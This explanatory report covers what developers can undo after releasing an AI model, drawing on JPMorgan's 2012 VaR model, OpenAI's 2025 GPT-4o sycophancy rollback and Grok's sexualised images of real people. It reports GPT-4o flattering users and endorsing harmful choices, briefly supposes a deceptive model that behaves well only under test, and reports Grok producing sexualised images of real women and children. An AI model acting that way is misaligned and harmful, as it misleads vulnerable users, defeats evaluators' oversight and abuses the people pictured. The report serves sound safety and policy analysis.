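# Undoing an AI release: what a safety review can still achieve after launch

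## What can be undone after an AI model is released

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a partner company controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code.

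What a developer can do about a flaw found after launch depends largely on how the model was released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a careful developer can patch or withdraw a hazardous hosted model, while published weights spread quickly and irreversibly. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". That is true, but withdrawing a hosted model also has limits, because it stops future use without reversing the effects of past use.

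In banking, validation is an independent check that a model works as intended and that the bank knows its limits. Banking rules put this check before first use. An AI model can go through an equivalent check, which includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to get round its safeguards, but some developers release a model before that work is complete. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives three reasons why even a complete review misses things: the testing tools are young, the range of possible uses is very wide, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users also find ways to extend a model after launch, for instance by connecting it to other software. A late review is a safety review, or part of one, completed after release.

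The possible remedies after release are a patch, a rollback, a withdrawal and a recall. A patch changes the released model or its safeguards and leaves the model available. For example, the developer may retrain a safety classifier to catch a new jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. A rollback replaces the released version with the earlier one. A withdrawal ends the developer's own supply of the model, whether or not copies remain elsewhere. A recall gets back or disables copies already in other hands, and nobody has a reliable way of doing this for published weights. In public debate, "recall" is used more loosely. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, speakers discussed mechanisms to "recall" dangerous models from the market, which for a hosted model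 amounts to withdrawal.

### How a provider rolls back a hosted model

The practice of rolling back a release comes from ordinary software. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes how it works at Google, where a team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release rolls it back before investigating. Hilton advises against writing a quick patch instead, because engineers under pressure make mistakes and a hurried patch may leave the fault in place or make it worse, whereas the team already knows how the previous version behaves.

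Google's engineers also limit the damage in advance by sending only a small share of traffic to a new version and comparing it with the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The method needs a signal that the servers can count, such as error codes. A server records a harmful answer from a language model as a successful reply, so a safety flaw can pass this stage unless somebody measures it.

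A provider can roll back only if it still has the old version. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can offer those models again. Keeping an old model ready to answer requests is harder than storing it, because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models in service.

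The provider then redirects traffic to the old version. Software in front of the servers assigns each request to a version, and engineers change its settings, usually for one group of users at a time. When OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT model in April 2025, the change reached all free users before all paying users, according to a message from chief executive Sam Altman reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the full rollback took around 24 hours, a pace the company chose to keep the service stable. The night before the rollback began, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quick, partial fix reduced the harm while the rollback got under way.

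Server capacity is one reason why this takes hours. The provider reassigns the old version's machines as a new version takes over, and has to get them back before the traffic returns. According to the forum post *Economics of Claude 3 inference*, machines can't serve anyone while they switch models, and loading the weights can take about as long as a cold start. Caches are another problem, according to tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity*, an engineer's blog post. Providers store the processed form of text that customers send repeatedly, which makes that input five to ten times cheaper, but each cache works for only one version. A restored model therefore starts with a partly empty cache and is slower and more expensive until the cache fills, so the post recommends moving traffic back in stages. It also says that rollbacks typically take seven hours, but gives no data. OpenAI's 24 hours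 is better supported, though it comes from a single occasion.

Many customers use a model through another company's cloud service, and a change has to reach that service too, sometimes after a long delay. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points out that Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, so it must validate any infrastructure change on every platform and configuration. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic fixed a fault in how it routed requests. According to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, the fix was complete on Google's cloud service twelve days later, on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. This fault affected quality, and a company would presumably fix a dangerous one faster. Where a partner holds the weights itself, O'Brien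 and colleagues want the developer to make sure beforehand that the partner will comply.

Withdrawing the new version also affects customers who have built products on it. Some request a model by a general name, which the provider can point at a different version without telling them. Others name an exact version, and their products stop working if that version is withdrawn. The older model may also lack something a product needs. For example, if it can take in less text at once, the longest prompts will fail. Hilton advises assuming that any service may go back by one version, and waiting for a further release before relying on a new feature. For customers with critical uses, O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback in advance, which may be an older model, conventional software or human staff, and contacting these customers first.

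Going back to an earlier version fixes a fault only if that version doesn't have the same fault. If the developer cannot tell whether it does, the framework in *Deployment corrections* allows for withdrawing previous versions as well.

### What stays out of reach

Copies of a model's weights are the clearest example of something a developer cannot take back. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can keep the same version for as long as they like without depending on a provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a benefit for privacy and stability, but it also makes misuse hard or impossible to monitor. Users can remove any safety classifier that came with the model and retrain the model until it stops refusing; Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained for this purpose. If the developer takes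 down the original, others can upload it again, as has happened with several models. A hosted model loses its protection in the same way if someone steals its weights.

Cost somewhat limits who can run a released model. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. However, small models run on a personal computer, and anyone can rent chips by the hour. Because most large-scale use is on rented machines, O'Brien and colleagues see cloud companies as a second point of control that can help trace and shut down a harmful deployment. That would slow a large operation but have little effect on someone running a small model on a laptop.

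Providers that host their own models cannot take back outputs either. If a model has written out the design of a dangerous pathogen and the user has passed it on, closing the account is too late. O'Brien and colleagues say that containment has failed in this example, but that new restrictions may still prevent a repeat. They conclude that some filters must act automatically, before the text leaves the server.

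Switching off a model that acts as an agent, sending messages or changing files on a user's behalf, does not reverse what it has already done. Automated systems can do a great deal before anyone intervenes. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Some actions can be undone, such as deleting a file that has a backup, but only by whoever runs the affected system, not by the model's provider.

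Users also come to depend on a model more over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models once many products rely on them, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths. Users can become attached to a model too. In February 2026 Anthropic kept its retired model Claude Opus 3 available, describing it as "beloved by many users", but repeated that it could not afford to do this for every model. A review that recommends withdrawal will therefore meet more resistance the later it comes.

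After a model is withdrawn, its least visible remaining effects are in other models. In distillation, developers have a strong "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then train a smaller "student" model on the results. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which appeared in AsiaOne, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The team then used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can reuse saved answers like these without going back to the provider.

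Withdrawing a teacher model after a late review does not affect a student model already trained on its answers. Five thousand answers is a small number for a service with millions of users, so even a short release can produce enough to train a student. The teacher's safety classifier stays on the provider's servers, so the student has only the safeguards its own developer adds. Distillation preserves selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model in full, and how much ability it transfers is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is a competing model, so they can close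 an account that breaks those terms, but they cannot remove what the student has learned.

### What a late review can lead to

*Deployment corrections*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in September 2023, is an early attempt to plan for these situations. It notes that there was very little public work on what to do after release, and it borrows from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Its process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides which findings would trigger a response and who has the authority to order it at any hour. The five classes of response are restricting particular users, capping the number of requests, removing or filtering certain abilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine these, for example by keeping a model available only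 to hospitals.

A late review may lead to any of these steps, and it may also produce a public warning or lessons for the next model. How widely each result takes effect depends on the type of release.

| Result of the review | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Reaches all users once every server and partner cloud has it | Reaches only people who choose to download the new version |
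| Limits on use | The provider can block accounts, cap requests or switch off features | The developer can change the licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Withdrawal | Ends access once partners comply | Removes the official copy; other copies keep working |
| Public warning | Helps users, regulators and developers of similar models | Does the same, and may be the only measure that reaches people who hold copies |
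| Better next release | Prevents a repetition of the flaw | Prevents a repetition in the new model; the old one stays in circulation |

The framework's main limit is that it applies only to models whose developer, or another company upstream, controls access. The authors regard its restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models, so their first recommendation is that developers keep control of access. They also doubt that companies will always use that control, because a company that withdraws a model loses revenue and perhaps customers while a less cautious competitor carries on. They therefore suggest industry standards, financial incentives or regulation to support the decision to withdraw a model.

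Later work has mostly added to the framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same group, treats deployment corrections as one layer in a wider defence and stresses that they need continuous logging and thresholds fixed in advance. For open-weight models, the emphasis has shifted to measures taken before release. Casper and colleagues mention pulling and replacing hazardous models only in a list of measures outside the scope of their paper. The technical problems they do address include staged release, in which a developer first gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses, while it can still change its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights.

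## A bank withdraws a model: JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012

Banks use models to set prices, decide on loans and estimate how much they could lose. New guidance on managing these models came on 17 April 2026 from three US regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced guidance from April 2011 known as SR 11-7.

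Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank may start using a model earlier in some circumstances, such as an urgent business need. According to the regulators, sound practice is then to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation.

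The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to what they call unsafe or unsound practices. They expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and some kinds of AI but excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a chatbot must therefore decide for itself which checks it needs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

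### Retiring a model

When a model no longer performs as expected, SR 26-2 mentions adjusting the model or its results, or redeveloping it, but has no separate step for taking it out of use. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats decommissioning as a stage of a model's life, alongside design, review, deployment and monitoring. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines decommissioning as the formal retirement of a model from active use. The reasons may include a severe failure, repeated warnings from monitoring or out-of-date data.

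Under Guideline E-23 from OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, a bank that retires a model should first alert everyone concerned. It should keep the old model and its documentation for a set period, as a benchmark or a fallback, and watch for effects on whatever relied on the model. If the model came from another company, the bank has to work out what else it needs to do. OSFI released this version of the guideline in September 2025, according to the law firm Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

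British rules are less specific about retirement. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to keep retired models in their model inventory. The reasons for retiring a model can help the designers of later ones, and the old model can serve as a check on its successor. When a bank materially changes a model, the authority also expects it to compare the results from before and after the change with what actually happened. JPMorgan did not compare its old and new models in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued.

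### How the new model came into use

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a set of credit derivatives, which are contracts that work rather like insurance against borrowers failing to repay. The bank intended the portfolio to offset some of its own losses if borrowers defaulted. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what happened and draws on internal emails, recorded telephone calls and interviews.

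Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate, based on past results, of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period. JPMorgan calculated a one-day figure by averaging the losses on the 33 worst of the previous 264 trading days, and expected to lose more than that on about five days in a hundred. At the start of 2012, the VaR limit was $95 million for the Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank.

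In 2011 the unit began work on a new VaR model. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, designed it, though he had never designed a VaR model before. Hagan told the Subcommittee that he built it in October and November 2011 and felt "rushed" by his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. The bank denied that it had produced the model at short notice and said that planning and development had taken more than a year.

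The bank had a reasonable case for a new model, since both it and Hagan thought the old one overstated risk. If the old model had been accurate, losses would have exceeded the VaR figure on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said they had not done so once in the previous year.

However, the unit also stood to gain from a lower VaR figure. A bank's required capital depends on its risk-weighted assets, a measure of its holdings adjusted for risk that is calculated partly from VaR. JPMorgan had told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets. In December 2011 Martin-Artajo proposed a $13 billion reduction, with $7 billion coming from model changes. The new VaR model was to contribute only $0.5 billion.

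By 9 January 2012, the unit's VaR had reached $88 million and the whole bank's had reached $123 million. The traders kept buying, and on 16 January they pushed both the unit and the bank over their VaR limits. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. Managers could have ordered the traders to reduce their positions. Instead, the unit's chief risk officer told his superior that the most important remedy was the new model, which would cut the unit's VaR by 44%.

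On 23 January chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The increase was to expire on 31 January, and the bank expected to have the new model in place by then. Dimon later said he could normally make such decisions in seconds, relying on his risk managers. The unit's own limit rose to $105 million for the same period, and by 27 January it had exceeded that too. Meanwhile Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

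The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the results for 27 January. For the same positions that day, the unit's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. Hagan told the Subcommittee that the size of the drop surprised him and that he had not known about it at the time.

### What the reviewers had and had not validated

The bank's Model Review Group, which was responsible for reviewing and approving VaR models, examined this one. It found mathematical and operational problems and asked the developers for plans to fix them, with dates. The developers set no dates and never completed the plans. On 27 January staff agreed by email to start using the model before the review was finished if that month's tests looked all right.

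| Part of the model | Position when the bank approved it |
|---|---|
| Method | The group had reviewed it, but the problems it found were still open |
| Back-testing (checking the model against past results) | The group had done only a little, because the unit lacked the data for more |
| Comparison with the old model | The group had not made one; the bank normally ran two models side by side for several months |
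| Daily operation | The group knew that staff entered data by hand into spreadsheets and called this "error prone"; it asked for an automated system |
| One component written by Hagan | The group had neither tested nor approved it |

The bank had therefore partly validated the model and formally approved it. The largest gaps were in the version that staff ran each day, rather than in the method on paper.

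Many of the later faults also turned up there. Hagan ran the model himself, and said he never received enough money for a database that would feed in trading data automatically. Entering the data often took hours. He did not notice until April or May that the spreadsheets were giving wrong results. In mid-April a colleague found that a fault in the market data had understated the VaR by about $10 million for five business days.

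The calculations also contained errors. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes a mistake in a spreadsheet formula that lowered the VaR. The bank's own task force, quoted by the Subcommittee, found that one error probably halved the volatility that the model took into account. Running the old and new models together for a few months would have given staff a large difference to explain, though it might not have led them straight to this formula.

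SR 26-2 would now allow a bank to use a model early for an urgent business need, and JPMorgan might have argued that it had one. But it did not add the kind of controls the guidance suggests. Someone at the bank recommended lowering the unit's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it unchanged. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, later explained that "everything can't happen at once". Because the new model cut measured risk in half, the traders could take on much more risk under the old limit.

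The OCC did not step in either. JPMorgan sent it copies of internal emails about the change, but the OCC asked no questions at the time. In November 2012, after the losses, the OCC concluded that the bank's management of VaR models was weak and amounted to an unsafe and unsound practice. US regulators could still act against unsafe and unsound practices today, even though SR 26-2 itself is not enforceable.

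### What the bank recovered in May

On 10 May 2012 Dimon announced that the bank considered the new model inadequate and had gone back to the old one. In the terms used for AI models, this was a rollback as well as a withdrawal, and it gave the bank a more reliable measurement again. Under the old model, the unit would have been over its limit continuously since mid-January. On 6 April its VaR would have been $192 million, compared with $68 million under the new model.

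The positions remained after the bank withdrew the model. The portfolio had grown from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. These net notional amounts measure the debt that the contracts insure, not what the bank paid for them. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), the bank needed the rest of the year to unwind the positions. Other investors knew what it held and traded against it. The bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion on 10 May, and they reached $6.2 billion by December.

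The bank reported roughly two-thirds of the loss after it had withdrawn the model. Some of this loss had occurred earlier but had not been reported, because the traders had been valuing their positions at the most favourable prices they could. In July the bank moved $660 million of losses back into the first quarter. Even after this correction, most of the $6.2 billion loss came after March.

The withdrawal also came too late to stop the buying, because Drew had already ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, nearly seven weeks earlier. She gave the order because the portfolio had broken a different limit, based on how much it would lose if the market's charge for credit risk rose by a tenth. Restoring the old model in May could therefore prevent little in this portfolio, but it did correct the figures that managers, investors and regulators relied on.

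An earlier withdrawal could have done more, because the portfolio was still growing. The bank's modelling group measured a $33 billion increase from January to February in positions that would lose money if credit conditions worsened. In a January presentation, the trader Bruno Iksil estimated that actively shrinking the portfolio would cost $590 million under the bank's standard method for calculating risk-weighted assets. Because he was estimating a reduction rather than a complete exit, the figure is only roughly comparable with the final loss.

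The bank also used the withdrawal to defend not telling investors in April that it had changed the model. *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a news story republished by Better Markets, reports the bank's explanation to the US securities regulator. The bank called the new model an "interim change" and believed it had not been obliged to disclose the change earlier, because it had reversed it before filing its quarterly report in May. By then the traders had already taken the extra risk that the model allowed.

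### How much the model was to blame

Several facts suggest that the model was not the main cause. The portfolio was losing money before the change, and by 24 January Iksil was writing that it had begun to "lose money in an uncontrollable way". The bank had already responded to a warning from the old model by raising the limit. Managers had also given the traders aims that were hard to combine. According to Zeissler and colleagues, the traders were to reduce risk-weighted assets at little cost while keeping the chance to profit if companies went bankrupt.

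The unit ignored other warnings too. One measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in a worst case. Based on positions on 22 February, the estimate was $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. The unit's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage", though he later said he meant they were unreliable. Since the bank dismissed this estimate, it might well have dismissed a correct VaR figure too.

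The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, however, concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model. The OCC told the subcommittee that, without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk. Dimon testified that the model "allowed them to take more risk and it contributed to what happened". Iksil wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR was one reason he had not bought as much as he wanted in January.

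The OCC's view depends on the bank enforcing its limit, and in January the bank had raised the limit instead. But that increase was small and temporary. Under the old model, the unit's VaR on 6 April would have been about twice its normal limit. To let the trading continue, senior managers would have had to approve much larger increases, probably more than once. The new model made these approvals unnecessary. Without it, managers might still have let the trading continue, but the decision would have been explicit and Dimon would have seen it.

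Most plausibly, the trading strategy and weak supervision caused the losses, and the model allowed them to become much larger. The Subcommittee also held that the model change was not solely responsible, and it criticised the bank for leaving the limit unchanged. A lower limit might have contained the growth even with a faulty model, although a limit of $70 million would still have been above the model's first result of $66 million.

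### Why banks can usually withdraw a model

JPMorgan could replace its model quickly because it ran the model itself. The unit ran the calculations in its own spreadsheets, so the bank did not have to find copies elsewhere or persuade anyone outside to stop using them. A developer that has published a model's weights does not control the copies in this way.

The bank also knew who used the results. Its most senior managers received daily VaR updates, and the figures went into its regulatory filings. British regulators now ask banks to record the owner and users of every model, and Canadian regulators will require them to track which models depend on others. With such records, a bank that retires a model knows whom to tell and what to check. The provider of a hosted AI model can usually contact its customers but may know much less about how they use the answers.

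Finally, JPMorgan could return to an older model that it had used for several years, and the risk manager who designed it still worked in the unit. The bank believed that any errors in the old model were on the cautious side, which made it a fairly safe fallback. In September 2012 the bank replaced it with another version, and Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) counts at least four models for this portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013.

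Banks do not always have these advantages. They buy some models from outside suppliers, who may not share the code or data, as the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators acknowledge in SR 26-2. A bank that has to stop using such a model may not be able to repair or rebuild it. Models also use one another's outputs, so withdrawing one can disrupt several others. OSFI therefore asks for monitoring after a bank stops using a model.

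JPMorgan had none of these difficulties with its new VaR model. It could have withdrawn the model at any time from January, but took more than three months to do so. Neither the Model Review Group nor the unit's risk managers had checked whether anyone had replaced the spreadsheets.

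## Two hosted chatbots changed after release: GPT-4o in 2025 and Grok in 2026

AI companies that host their models have as much control over them as JPMorgan had over its risk model, but their decisions affect many more people. OpenAI used this control within days when a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025. The social network X and its owner, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, took longer to act in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

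### How a flattering model passed review

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025, and OpenAI updated it several times under the same name. The April 2025 update made it sycophantic. OpenAI wrote that it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, it reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication.

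The fault arose in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. It also made other changes, and each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

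OpenAI reviewed the update before launch, and automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour gave mostly good results. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

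OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. Those users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Flattery could easily produce both results, so the test may have made the fault look like an improvement.

Staff who tried the model by hand noticed a problem, but accounts differ on how clearly they described it. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. On either account, the company had a warning before launch and gave more weight to the trial results. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

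The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the day-long rollback on Monday. Most users therefore had the update for roughly four days.

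OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the trial data look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had told users little about this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

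These measures address what went wrong in April, but the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo linked to Turley's message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

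### What the rollback did not fix

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and this was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March update had made the model better at maths, science and coding. The company removed the worst version but again gave hundreds of millions of people a day a model it knew was too sycophantic.

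Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, questioned in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the problem had gone away. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how developers train models. GPT-5 brought a larger improvement in August, as it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

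A rollback also could not change conversations that had already happened, or what people did afterwards. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them acted on bad advice during those four days.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters describe a problem that lasted through the spring and summer, and they do not attribute these cases to the April update. In one fatal case, the conversations about suicide had begun in March. The choice of the March version therefore matters more than the speed of the rollback, because people used that version for much longer than four days.

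After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their condition. But ChatGPT has so many users that a fault affecting only a small share of them can still be serious.

### What users lost when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice and replaced it with GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

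OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, though that was probably still a few hundred thousand people. The company said newer models had improved and it wanted to focus on them. The reaction shows what users might lose when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, although that was not why OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

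The loss was practical for some users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts about the August removal and quotes a user who called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Of those posts, 402 (27%) expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning".

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu concludes that a newer version is not necessarily a replacement for people who have built habits around an older one. The posts come from people who cared enough to join a public argument, so they show the kinds of loss users experienced but not how common each was.

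OpenAI had also tried restricting GPT-4o without withdrawing it. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This kept GPT-4o available but limited its use where the risk was greater. Users also complained about the switching, because those who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o could find themselves talking to a different model.

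After February, API customers could still use GPT-4o, but only in older versions. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, and it offered no fixed copy from after November 2024. Some users had already started building their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

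Users' attachment to a model can itself be a safety concern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI's decision in August gives the warning some support. After customers protested, the company restored a model within about a day, even though it had publicly acknowledged the model's flattery in the spring. But many of the objections concerned work and the lack of notice. A company can reduce those problems by giving people time to switch, though it cannot give them much time if the model is dangerous.

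### Grok's pictures of real people

Grok is also a hosted model. People can use it privately through an app, a website or a chatbot inside X, or write to its X account, which replies publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or show them in bikinis or sexual poses, often without the knowledge of the people pictured.

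Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) count more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, each estimated how many were sexualised.

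| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI analysis of the sample, extended to all images |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
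| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days |

The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more days and more kinds of people. The Center also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not examine users' requests. The Center's total may therefore include pictures of people who do not exist.

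Its figure for children, more than 23,000, comes from 101 images in the sample. With so few images, the true number could be about a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone. Neither estimate measures how many different people users targeted, or how many of those people had consented.

Tools for making such pictures already existed, so some users could have made them elsewhere, but few combined Grok's ease of use with a large public audience. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 at its peak in 2023, though videos and still images are not directly comparable. The jump in Grok's output within days suggests that people would not have made most of these pictures without it.

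### What X restricted, and when

At first the company answered media questions only with the phrase "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). X's safety team published a fuller response on 3 January, which Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). The team said that X removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts, and that anyone who asked Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. It announced no changes to Grok.

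By 6 January several governments had complained, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. The same day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that engagement on the site had just reached its highest level ever. Bier did not mention the images, and the post does not show that they caused the increase.

X made its first restriction on 8 January (9 January in some reports), limiting image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could continue. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* that critics accused the company of "monetizing abuse".

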